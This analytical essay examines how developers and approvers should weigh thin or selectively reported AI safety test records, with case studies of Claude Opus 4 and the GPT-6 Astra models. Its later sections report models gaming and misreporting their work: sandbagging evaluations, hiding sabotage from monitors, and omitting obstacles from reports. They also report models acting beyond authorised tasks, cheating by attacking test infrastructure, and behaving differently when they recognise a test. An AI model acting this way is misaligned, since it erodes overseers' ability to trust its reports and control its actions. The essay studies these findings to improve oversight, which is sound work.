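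The best remedy is to give the less-tested system more runs, and fewer than 450 can be enough. If C's next 40 runs were also clean, which has a 56% chance under a uniform prior, its upper value would fall to 2.17%, below D's. A developer who can't run more tests could use Gajdos and colleagues' milder rule, which puts weight ε on the worst case. D's test results then affect the choice again. With 9 failures in D's record, the developer would choose D if ε is above 0.04, but with 17, only if ε is above 0.96.

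### More of the same bad news

Even when two records show the same frequency, the longer one can be the worse sign. Take systems A and B from the earlier comparison, which failed once in 50 runs and 10 times in 500. Suppose the developer had good reason before testing to expect a failure rate of 0.1% from each, and held that belief as firmly as if it came from 1,000 runs. The estimates are then

A: (1 + 1)/(1,000 + 50) = 0.19%

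B: (1 + 10)/(1,000 + 500) = 0.73%.

The less-tested system is the better bet, by 0.27 per job with full deployment.

A formula that Bricet gives for a Bayesian chooser explains why. The estimate after seeing the data is

λ = δμ + (1 − δ)f,

where μ is the prior guess, f is the observed frequency, and δ is the weight on the prior, which falls as observations accumulate. If the prior is worth s runs and the record has n, then δ = s/(s + n). That is 0.95 for A and 0.67 for B. The formula can also take the form f + δ(μ − f), so when two systems have the same μ and the same f, their estimates differ only through δ:

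λ(short record) − λ(long record) = (δ(short) − δ(long)) × (μ − f).

The first bracket is always positive, because a short record leaves more weight on the prior. Which system has the lower estimate therefore depends on whether the results were better or worse than the developer expected. The system with more tests has the lower estimate if the failure frequency f is below μ, and the higher estimate if f is above μ. In the example, the difference is (0.952 − 0.667) × (0.1% − 2%), or −0.54 percentage points.

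A uniform prior sets μ at 50%, so almost any failure frequency a developer would consider acceptable is lower than the prior predicts. This is why B came out ahead under that prior in the earlier comparison. Bricet's participants seem to have started from a guess near half and half, which is natural for a bag with two colours. The Bayesian answers tended to fit a prior above the observed share of blue when few of the past draws were blue, and below it when most were. A reviewer who starts from the same guess in a safety decision will find a 2% failure rate reassuring even when there was good reason to expect 0.1%.

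But the prior should carry this much weight only if there is good reason to trust it. If the developer's beliefs were right, the chance of 10 or more failures in B's 500 runs would be about 1 in 60,000, so B's record is strong evidence against those beliefs. Whether that matters for A depends on where the prior came from. Suppose there was a 10% chance from the start that the prior was worthless and the developer should have used a uniform one.

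| What the developer believes about the prior | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|
| It is sound | 0.19% | 0.73% |
| It may be worthless, separately for each system | 0.36% | 2.1% |
| It may be worthless, for both systems or neither | 3.5% | 2.0% |

In the second row, B's failures discredit only the prior for B, so A looks even better by comparison. In the third, they also discredit the prior for A. That leaves only A's own 50 runs in its favour, and B is again the better choice. The third row applies to two models from the same training process whose good reputation is based on the same predecessor.

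A developer can recognize this error when failures are more frequent than it forecast, but only if it wrote the forecast down before testing. To correct the error, the developer should update its estimate for each system, starting from that forecast, and then check whether the results were plausible under it. If they weren't, the developer should find out why before relying on the forecast for any other system.

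### Long tests of the wrong thing

The advantage of 500 clean runs over 50 shrinks if most of the 500 were unlike the jobs the system will do in use. Suppose only 20% resembled those jobs, and the rest could not have revealed a serious failure. Then only about 100 runs count, and the upper end of the imprecise Dirichlet range is 1.96% instead of 0.40%.

| Share of the 500 runs that resemble deployment | Runs that count | Upper value of the range | Worst-case value of full deployment |
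|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 500 | 0.40% | 0.80 |
| 20% | 100 | 1.96% | 0.02 |
| 10% | 50 | 3.85% | −0.92 |
| 1% | 5 | 29% | −13.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | −49 |

A rival system with 120 clean runs under realistic conditions has an upper value of 1.64%. A developer who counts every run would choose the system with 500 runs, but if only 20% of those are relevant, it has 100 relevant runs to the rival's 120.

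The developer often doesn't know the share of runs that are relevant. If it could be anywhere from 1% to 20%, the 500 clean runs narrow the range only to 0 to 29%, because the range has to allow for the 1%. If it's possible that none of the runs were relevant, the range stays at 0 to 100% however many are clean. Eichberger and Guerdjikova give the similar example of a film-rental website that recommends films. Its records of other customers may leave a wide set of probabilities for what a new customer will like, but a returning customer's own long history can reduce the set to a single probability.

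The imprecise Dirichlet model has a related and more surprising weakness. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009) studies cases in which people can't observe what they care about, such as a patient's health, and see only an imperfect indicator of it, such as a medical test result. It gives a condition under which a person who starts from near-ignorance, as in the imprecise Dirichlet model, learns nothing from the indicator.

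In the running example, suppose the scoring software marks one in ten serious failures as clean. A system that failed on every job would then produce 50 clean scores with probability 0.1^50, which is tiny but not zero. The model's priors can come arbitrarily close to certainty of failure, so some are too extreme for even this evidence to move them much, and the range stays at 0 to 100%. With perfect scoring the problem disappears, because one clean run proves that the system doesn't always fail.

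*Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2007), an earlier version of the work, concludes that the result raises "serious doubts" about using near-ignorance in real applications. The developer's problem comes from the extreme priors, not the scoring error. If the set excludes prior guesses above 50%, the upper value after 50 clean scores is 2.1%, compared with 1.9% for perfect scoring. The imprecise Dirichlet ranges quoted for clean records therefore hold only if the scoring is perfect or the developer rules out some priors in advance.

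Another reason to doubt the share is that many AI models can tell a test from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found traces of this distinction in the internal states of all six models it examined. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was in a test. Recognising a test can distort the result in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model may behave well because it has recognised a test, or badly because its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

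The size of the distortion is unclear. Studies cited in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) link recognising a test to more refusals and inflated safety scores. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another 2026 finding that when reasoning models say they are in a test, this has little effect on their behaviour. After experiments on 37 open models, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure. If a model recognised 400 of the 500 runs as tests and behaved differently because of it, only the other 100 would count as evidence, and nobody could tell from the scores which ones they were.

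A developer should suspect this error when the longer record comes from the cheaper tests, or when the same system scores differently under more realistic conditions. The developer should then measure what share of the test runs are realistic instead of adding more runs. One way is to put an older model through the same tests. If the older model fails on 3% of real jobs, it should fail about 15 times in 500 runs if all of them are realistic, but only about 3 times if a fifth are. The estimate would be rough, and a newer model might recognise tests that the older one didn't, but the developer would still learn more from it than from another 500 runs of the same kind without a failure.

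### Testing until the result is clean

Twenty rounds of testing may provide little evidence that a system is safe if its developer reports only the last round. A system that fails seriously in 5% of runs has about an 8% chance of completing a series of 50 runs without a serious failure. Over 20 such series, it has about an 80% chance of doing so at least once.

| Serious-failure rate p | Chance that one series of 50 is clean | Chance of at least one clean series in 20 |
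|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 78% | Nearly 100% |
| 2% | 36% | Nearly 100% |
| 5% | 8% | 80% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 10% |

The middle column is useful for telling good systems from bad ones, but the last column hardly helps. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.5% or 5%. After one planned series with no failures, the probability that p is 5% drops to 9%, and deploying is worth 0.55 per job. If the team was willing to run up to 20 series and eventually got one with no failures, that probability is still 44%, and deploying loses 0.25 per job.

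A system with a 5% failure rate needs 13 attempts on average to produce a series of 50 runs with no failures. By then it has done 650 runs with about 32 failures, and applying any of the standard methods to the full log would give an estimate close to 5%. But the report includes only the final 50 runs, so its readers can't see the earlier failures.

A team may object that it wasn't simply repeating the test, because it fixed faults between attempts. Fixing faults is what testing is for, and the earlier runs do then deserve less weight. But they rarely deserve none. In the similarity-weighted formula, 32 failures in 600 earlier runs and none in the last 50 give

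p = 32w / (50 + 600w).

The estimate reaches the break-even point of 2.0% at a similarity of only 0.05, and it rises to 2.9% at 0.1. To get an estimate below break-even, the team would have to believe that its fixes made the old runs almost irrelevant. If it fixed only the prompts that had failed and then retested on the same prompts, the clean series would also be weak evidence about new prompts.

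Signs of this error include gaps in the numbering of runs, a computing bill for more runs than the report lists, and a series that starts again after each failure. The simplest remedy is to set the number of runs in advance, log every one, and estimate p from the whole log. A team that insists on being allowed 20 attempts could accept a harder test instead. Each series would need 108 clean runs instead of 50 to keep a system with a 5% failure rate from having more than an 8% chance of passing across all 20 attempts.

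### When clean results cast doubt on the test

Under some conditions, a clean run of tests can lower the probability that a system is safe, although the calculations so far assume that it never does. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the basic mechanism with a Roman pot found in Britain that is equally likely to be British or Italian. A laboratory test for a trace element is positive for 70% of British pots and 30% of Italian ones. In 1% of pots, however, the maker added the element deliberately, and the test is positive 90% of the time for those pots, wherever they came from.

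After 5 positive tests, the probability that the pot is British is 95%. After 20, it drops to 62%, because an ordinary British pot would almost certainly have tested negative at least once. This makes it more likely that the pot is one of the rare ones on which the test can't tell the two origins apart. The same calculation applies to witnesses who pick a suspect out of a police line-up. If one line-up in 10,000 is so biased that nearly everyone picks the suspect, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three. Gunn and colleagues connect this to an ancient Jewish law under which a defendant went free if all the judges condemned them.

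In these examples, confidence falls back towards its starting point of 50%. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, found that it can fall well below the starting point. They modelled an expert who judges whether a safety system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 occasions when people need it. The evidence comes from tests scored by an "oracle", a procedure that decides whether each result was correct. In one example, the expert is 99.6% confident in the claim at first. The system then passes all 17,921 tests, and the expert's confidence drops to 66.8%.

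The expert's other beliefs explain the drop. If the designers worked from a correct specification, the expert expects a failure rate of about 1 in 2,500. That is well within the claim, but it should still have produced about 7 failures in 17,921 tests. The absence of failures suggests that the oracle isn't detecting them, so the probability of a faulty oracle rises from 0.6% to 47%. The expert also thinks that a faulty oracle and a wrong specification tend to occur together, so the probability of a wrong specification rises from 0.4% to 33%. The expert expects a system built to a wrong specification to fail about a third of the time.

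The result therefore requires an expert who expects at least a few failures, thinks a faulty oracle would let most failures through (in the model, it passes everything), and believes that the faults which spoil the test also tend to spoil the system. Littlewood and Wright found the example by a computer search for beliefs that would produce the effect, and they take no position on whether real experts hold such beliefs. They also prove that in their model the effect can't occur when the claim is that the system *never* fails, because a perfect system passes every test and so another pass can't count against that claim.

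The developer in the running example could hold beliefs of this kind. Suppose they think there is a 95% chance that the scoring works and p is 1%, and a 5% chance that the same careless work spoiled both the scoring software and the system. In the second case, the software marks every run as clean and the system fails on 10% of jobs.

| Clean runs | Probability that p is 1% | Value of full deployment, per job |
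|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 0.28 |
| 50 | 92% | 0.14 |
| 100 | 87% | −0.07 |
| 500 | 11% | −3.50 |

Every clean run lowers the value of deploying. After about 90 clean runs, full deployment is worse than holding, and after about 270, so is deployment with limits. A developer who preferred the better-tested system would therefore choose the worse option. But these numbers depend heavily on the developer being certain that a sound system fails on 1% of jobs. If the developer had moved 20 percentage points of the 95% to the possibility that the system never fails, the probability that p is at most 1% would still be 80% after 500 clean runs. Most developers of a new AI system can't rule out a very low failure rate, so an effect this extreme is probably rare.

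If a system's test record is much cleaner than the developer forecast, such as no failures in 500 runs when a 1% forecast implied five, the scorer may be missing failures. More clean runs can't show whether the system is safer than forecast or the scorer is faulty. To find out, the developer can plant runs that are known to have failed seriously and check whether the scorer flags them. One correct flag is enough to rule out a scorer that passes everything. To be 95% confident that the scorer catches at least 90% of serious failures, the developer needs 29 planted failures, all of them flagged. If the scorer passes this check, the 500 clean runs are again evidence of safety, and the developer should conclude that the 1% forecast was too high.

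Another remedy is to add evidence of a different kind. Bloomfield and Littlewood's *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* examines this strategy, which borrows from the engineering practice of building critical systems with two different channels in case one fails. In one of Littlewood and Wright's examples, either clean tests or a successful formal check of the software would alone leave 12% doubt in the claim, and the two together leave 4.5%. In another, clean tests alone bring confidence to 99.96%, and adding a successful formal check lowers it to 96.7%. The second argument is useful only if its possible faults differ from those of the first. An AI developer who wanted to check an automated scorer would therefore learn more from human reviewers than from a second scorer built on the same model.

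### In defence of the preference

A developer who corrects the five errors can still reasonably lean towards the better-tested system, partly because people trust small samples too much. In 1971, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the "law of small numbers", the tendency to expect even a small sample to look like the population it came from. Bricet uses it to help explain why her participants treated 10 draws much like 100. A reviewer with this tendency will read too much into 50 clean runs, and a rule that favours longer records helps to offset that.

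This protection matters most when a developer picks the best of several candidates. Suppose ten systems all have a serious-failure rate of 3%, and the developer tests each of them 50 times. There is a 91% chance that at least one system will show no serious failures. A developer who judged by observed failure rates alone would release that system and lose 0.5 per job. With 500 tests each, almost certainly none of the ten would have a perfect record. A Bayesian with a good prior could correct for this without preferring more precise estimates, but few teams have a prior they can defend.

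The preference also encourages testing. If an approver, such as a company's board or a regulator, looks only at the observed frequency, a developer with 50 clean runs can't improve its record with a 51st and might spoil it. An approver who applies the max-min rule to the imprecise Dirichlet range gives the same developer a reason to do 49 more. However, the approver has to count only relevant runs, because otherwise the easiest way for the developer to improve its result is to add hundreds of easy ones.

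### When the developer knows more than the approver

A different defence is that people who avoid unknown odds are really wary of other people. Chen (2024), in *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?*, points out that in most versions of Ellsberg's experiment, the experimenter knows, or could know, what is in the ambiguous urn. Participants may be avoiding a bet against someone better informed, which is often wise. Al-Najjar and Weinstein make a similar suggestion, that people bring a habit of suspicion into the laboratory. Chen tested this explanation by removing the better-informed party.

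In the first experiment, 418 people in 16 sessions each chose one of two symbols, such as a heart or a smiley. For each participant, an imaginary coin landed on whichever symbol most of the others had chosen, so nobody, including the experimenter, knew the odds in advance. Participants could bet on this coin or on an ordinary fair one. In 14 of the 16 sessions, the ambiguous bets were more popular than the bets with known odds. In a second experiment, with real money at stake in the choice of bet, participants could bet on a draw from a virtual urn that the others had filled with symbols. They again tended to prefer the ambiguous bets.

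This reverses Ellsberg's pattern, but it doesn't prove that suspicion was the cause. Participants tended to bet on the symbol they had chosen themselves, so they may have believed they could guess what others would do and that their odds were better than even. Chen accepts that this could have masked a small aversion to ambiguity. Other studies have found conflicting results. Li, Turmunkh and Wakker also let fellow participants fill the urn and found no aversion. Oechssler and Roomets filled their urn using a board of nails, which volunteers had hammered in without knowing the board's purpose, and most participants still avoided the urn.

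If suspicion does explain much of the aversion, the relevance of that aversion depends on who is deciding. A developer that can see every log and failed run faces no better-informed party, except perhaps its own test team, and has little reason for caution beyond what the estimates already include. An approver does face a better-informed party, because the developer knows how many test series it ran, which results it left out, and how realistic the tests were. Barrett and colleagues add that companies building on frontier models would benefit from a safety case for the model itself (a structured argument, with evidence, that it is safe), but that frontier developers do not currently make these available.

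The approver should then ask why the developer submitted this particular evidence. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) shows that favourable evidence can rationally lower a person's belief if someone could easily have made it stronger. Suppose half of all systems practically never fail and half fail on 5% of jobs. Runs are cheap, so nine in ten developers of the good systems submit 500 clean runs, and the rest submit 50. A bad system has almost no chance of 500 clean runs in a row, but with up to 20 attempts its developer can obtain a clean series of 50 about 80% of the time. An approver who receives 50 clean runs should put the probability of a good system at

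0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8) = 11%,

down from 50% before the developer submitted anything. If the approver knew that every developer had made only one attempt, the same 50 runs would raise the probability to about 57%.

Demanding a longer record doesn't solve this problem if the developer still chooses which runs to submit. If a system fails on 5% of jobs, its developer can collect 500 clean runs from about 526 attempts. An approver can learn more from 50 runs on jobs it chose itself, with access to the full log, than from 500 runs the developer selected.

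Reported failures can strengthen a developer's case. System D's nine failures are evidence that its scorer can detect serious failures and that its developer reports them. C's clean record is not evidence of either. An approver who has no other way to check may have good reason to prefer D, but the developer, who can inspect C's scorer and logs directly, should probably prefer C.

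## How developers have decided on thin evidence

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published reasons for releasing, restricting or holding back a model whose tests left important questions open. Their explanations don't mention max-min, minimax regret or any other formal rule, but they show what each company treated as the default when the evidence didn't settle the decision.

### Claude Opus 4: safeguards without proof of need

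In May 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy matched a model's protections to its AI Safety Level (ASL). A model needed the stronger ASL-3 protections if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that a model also needed them if the company had not yet determined that it was far enough below that threshold. An unclear result was therefore a reason for more protection.

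The results for Claude Opus 4 were unclear. In one trial, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only ordinary internet resources, while others could also use a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. Each group had 8 to 10 people, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Uplift over internet only |
|---|---|---|
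| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 times |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 times |

Anthropic had concluded in advance that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was within the acceptable range, and every participant made critical errors. Anthropic nevertheless considered the result too close to the lower threshold to rule out the need for ASL-3.

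That caution is justified because the groups were small. If the ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, a rough 95% interval for Opus 4's uplift is 1.8 to 3.6, which includes the 2.8 threshold. For Sonnet 4, which Anthropic judged below the ASL-3 bar, the interval is 1.2 to 2.5. If the ± figures are standard errors instead, the interval for Opus 4 is 0.8 to 7.6, which includes both thresholds.

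Other tests gave conflicting results. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72% on two long virology tasks. Anthropic took a score below 50% on these as reassuring and one above 80% as a sign that the model needed ASL-3. Opus 4 also did better than experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than the previous model and well short of the 27 that would have caused concern. But Anthropic considered the human grading of those questions unreliable. It was also unsure how much a better plan would help someone in a real laboratory, where hands-on skill may matter more.

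Anthropic released Opus 4 with the ASL-3 protections. Automated classifiers blocked a narrow range of information related to biological weapons, vetted organisations could apply for exemptions, and more than 100 security controls protected the model's weights (the trained parameters someone would need to steal to run it elsewhere). Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls the protections precautionary and says the company might return to the lower level of protection if Opus 4 turned out not to need them.

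The decision resembles limited deployment under the max-min rule, because Anthropic prepared for the more dangerous of the possibilities its tests had left open. It didn't prepare for every conceivable danger, since it also concluded that Opus 4 was far below the next level, ASL-4. A developer maximizing expected value might have made the same choice, because the classifiers added only moderate computing costs and Anthropic expected them to affect little legitimate use. Anthropic also wanted experience with the protections before a later model clearly needed them, a practical reason that didn't depend on the worst case.

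### GPT-6 Astra: Critical until shown otherwise

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

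On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an unreleased model. Its evidence was a few days of internal evaluations and experts' assessments. OpenAI treated Astra as Critical by default and paused internal work on it that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Later that month, OpenAI reported that many of these workloads were still waiting to move to more secure environments. It also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on hold to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

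OpenAI was sensible to hold some of the work while it tested the model further, because the results could change which safeguards it needed. By 1 September, it had enough evidence to class Astra as Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent ones. While taking it, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also escaped from a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system. A few successes like these are strong evidence that a model has a capability, though a few failures would be weak evidence that it lacks one.

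The safeguards were harder to judge. In a set of tests using cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's refusals, an attacker would get through at least once in ten attempts about 59% of the time. OpenAI also uses classifiers and account monitoring, so an attacker who gets past the refusals may still be stopped.

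Another evaluation gave the models very difficult hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security infrastructure. Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The strength of Astra's result depends on the number of tests. If there were fifty, the 95% upper bound on its rate of attempted cheating would still be 5.8%, as in the running example.

OpenAI decided that the safeguards were sufficient and began releasing Astra on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got it first, and that only a small group of trusted testers could use its strongest cyber functions. This resembles deployment with limits, with the tightest limits on the uses that could do the most harm. OpenAI selected users by how much it trusted them, rather than at random as in some partial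 releases.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected and could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI weighed this against better results elsewhere, including a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if similar monitors raised those flags, some of the improvement could reflect misbehaviour that they missed.

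### GPT-6.1 Astra held back, GPT-6.2 released

OpenAI made a different choice about Astra's next version, cancelling the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. However, Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* describes it as a better writer that could handle complex jobs on its own. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, called the decision a trade-off and said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

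This case was less ambiguous than the earlier ones because the tests had found the unwanted behaviour. They did not show how often it would occur in real use or how much harm it would do. Holding back the new version meant continuing to offer GPT-6 Astra, so users lost only the improvements. A developer weighing only expected value could have held it back for that reason alone, so the decision is not evidence of a special aversion to ambiguity. Limits would also have been less useful than they were for GPT-6 Astra, because a human check on risky actions works badly if the model misreports what it is doing.

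OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. The new model was also better at attacking software than GPT-6 Astra. In a test of recent browser flaws, it ran code of its own choosing in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for the earlier model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI tightened the default cyber restrictions and acknowledged that this would limit some legitimate security research.

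GPT-6.2 had some of the problems that had stopped GPT-6.1. According to the system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests. thezvi argues that similar scores suggest alignment has worsened, because evaluations tend to become more misleading as models improve.

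The omissions may have been milder than GPT-6.1's, or OpenAI may have accepted them in exchange for other improvements. Jain's explanation of the earlier decision included no numerical threshold, so outsiders can't use it to tell whether GPT-6.2 met the same standard or OpenAI relaxed the standard.

### One trial, opposite defaults

The trial of Opus 4 measured written plans, whereas a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues measured how well 153 novices did a series of biology tasks in a laboratory. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, as did 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Hong and colleagues also pooled the separate tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

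Opponents of restrictions can point out that the AI group completed the sequence slightly less often, and that the interval includes 1, the value for no effect. Supporters can reply that it also includes 2.62, which would be more than a doubling. Both sides describe the result correctly, but they disagree about whether to restrict by default when the evidence is unclear.

| Default | What the trial would need to show | Does it? | Decision |
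|---|---|---|---|
| Release unless there is evidence of harm | The whole interval is above 1 | No | Release |
| Restrict unless a doubling is ruled out | The whole interval is below 2 | No | Restrict |
| Restrict unless an uplift of 2.8 is ruled out | The whole interval is below 2.8 | Yes | Release |

The last row uses the lower threshold that Anthropic set for written plans. That threshold may be wrong for laboratory work, but the row shows that even a precautionary default can permit release if the developer tolerates enough uplift. A rule must therefore specify who has to prove their case and how much uplift is acceptable.

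A Bayesian can avoid choosing a default. If the uncertainty about the uplift is lognormal, the interval implies about an 85% probability that AI helps at all and a 13% probability that it at least doubles success. The decision then depends on how much harm a doubling would do and how much would be lost through the restrictions.

The lack of a statistically significant difference in completion rates is, on its own, weak evidence that AI doesn't help. A rough 95% interval for the ratio between the two rates is 0.2 to 2.8. Even if AI had doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference less than a third of the time. The trial also tested older models, so how much weight it deserves in a decision about a late-2026 model depends on how similar the models are.

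### Margins and the burden of proof

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice puts the burden of proof on developers who sign it. They must set criteria for acceptable risk, apply them with a safety margin, and go ahead only if the risks are acceptable. The margin must allow for capabilities that grow after the assessment, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and safeguards that people get around. The Code doesn't set a numerical size for the margin.

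In the running example, suppose a margin lowers the acceptable failure rate from 2% to 1%. Under the imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2, the developer needs 199 clean runs instead of 99 to bring the upper value below the limit. Under the exact 95% bound, it needs 299 instead of 149. The extra runs make sense if the margin covers something that the range leaves out, such as unrealistic tests. If the margin is supposed to cover the small sample, the developer is counting the same uncertainty twice.

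Since the Opus 4 decision, Anthropic has dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

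Such an exception makes sense if holding the system back can't be valued at 0 because a rival will release a similar one anyway. A developer would need evidence to show this. If every leading company has the same exception, each can cite the others as its reason to continue.

OpenAI's framework requires the company to minimise risks "sufficiently" and relies on people rather than a formula to judge what is sufficient. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In August 2026 the company was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

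In September OpenAI proposed safety cases for training runs. A developer would have to show safety before the finished model exists, so the evidence would have to come from earlier models, smaller runs and tests of the training environment. OpenAI had done something similar in August, when it used smaller-scale training and evaluations to decide whether to resume its largest run. The proposal is clearly useful for a model that could do harm before release. But it also relies more on judgements about how similar earlier models and smaller runs are to the new one, and those are hardest to defend when a large run is likely to produce new capabilities.

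### Stating confidence in a safety case

In a safety case, developers argue only that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). What is acceptable depends on the context, so the same 50 clean test runs may be enough for a supervised coding tool and far too few for an agent that makes payments.

A common format for a safety case divides it into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this format is harder to use for AI than for aircraft. Engineers build an aircraft to a specification and can analyse its parts, while developers discover many of an AI model's abilities only after training it. Often no certified system exists for comparison, so developers instead claim that the new system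 is no worse than the people or software it replaces. A supplier may also update the underlying model without notice, which weakens evidence gathered on the old version.

Such comparisons can hide the burden of proof. The interval in Hong and colleagues' trial supports the statement "the trial found no evidence that AI increases the risk" but not the similar-sounding "the trial shows that AI does not double the risk." A claim of "no worse than" needs a confidence level and an explicit limit on how much worse would be acceptable.

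Confidence also depends on the prior, the assumption made about the failure rate before testing. After 50 runs without a serious failure, a uniform prior gives 64% confidence that the serious-failure rate is below 2%, while the Jeffreys prior gives 85%. A safety case that reports only one of these figures leaves out the prior used to calculate it.

Srivastava and Sah use "confidence" differently, as a measure of whether the evidence is sufficient for a particular decision, much as "beyond reasonable doubt" is a standard for a conviction rather than a probability of guilt. They require any measure of confidence to match observed frequencies where people can check them, to have rules for combining evidence, to let an outsider retrace the reasoning, and to change coherently as evidence arrives. Under the last requirement, additional evidence consistent with earlier observations must not lower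 confidence. Littlewood and Wright's example, in which thousands of passed tests made an expert less confident, appears to violate this requirement. Srivastava and Sah do allow confidence to fall when new evidence reveals a problem, so the example meets the requirement only if a suspiciously clean test record counts as a problem.

Their sense of the word helps separate two questions that a single percentage can blur: how likely the system is to be safe, and whether anyone has checked well enough to act on that estimate.

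Barrett and colleagues use Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases that sets out the argument for a claim, the possible objections to it, and the risk that remains. They add a written statement of what the decision maker understands. The decision maker should be able to explain the case, reason from it, predict what would happen under different conditions, challenge it, and revise it. The decision maker should also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters.

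The requirement would make it harder to approve a release on the strength of a well-written document. But Barrett and colleagues applied their method to only two scenarios, one about a fictional robotics company and the other about a published argument for extreme AI risk. They devised tests of a decision maker's understanding but have not yet tried them.

### Objections to both defaults

Critics of precaution can object that a developer could keep saying "we cannot rule it out" indefinitely. Anthropic acknowledges in its ASL-3 report that determining a model's status takes longer as models approach a threshold. The next model may arrive before the company has determined the last one's status.

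A larger trial could have provided an end point for Opus 4. If the ± figures in the trial are standard deviations, as assumed earlier, and the uplift had stayed at 2.53 times, Anthropic would have needed about 117 people per group, instead of 8 to 10, to bring the upper end of a 95% interval below 2.8. A precautionary policy is easier to defend if the company specifies such a target in advance and says what it will do on reaching it.

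Precaution can also cause harm. Infobae reports that OpenAI considers GPT-6.2 less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity tasks, so defenders may find fewer flaws before attackers do. Some failures may also appear only in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that existing tests had not captured and that appeared during limited internal use of a model for long tasks. The company paused access, used the failures to build new tests, and then restored limited access.

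The opposite default, releasing a system because nobody has shown that it is harmful, rewards developers for not looking for harm. A developer that runs few tests is unlikely to find significant evidence of harm, and it controls much of the evidence that a critic would need. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from the time of the Opus 4 release, notes that the United States had no binding rules for frontier systems and that companies' safety policies were voluntary. A company that doubted its evidence could therefore change either its safeguards or its policy.

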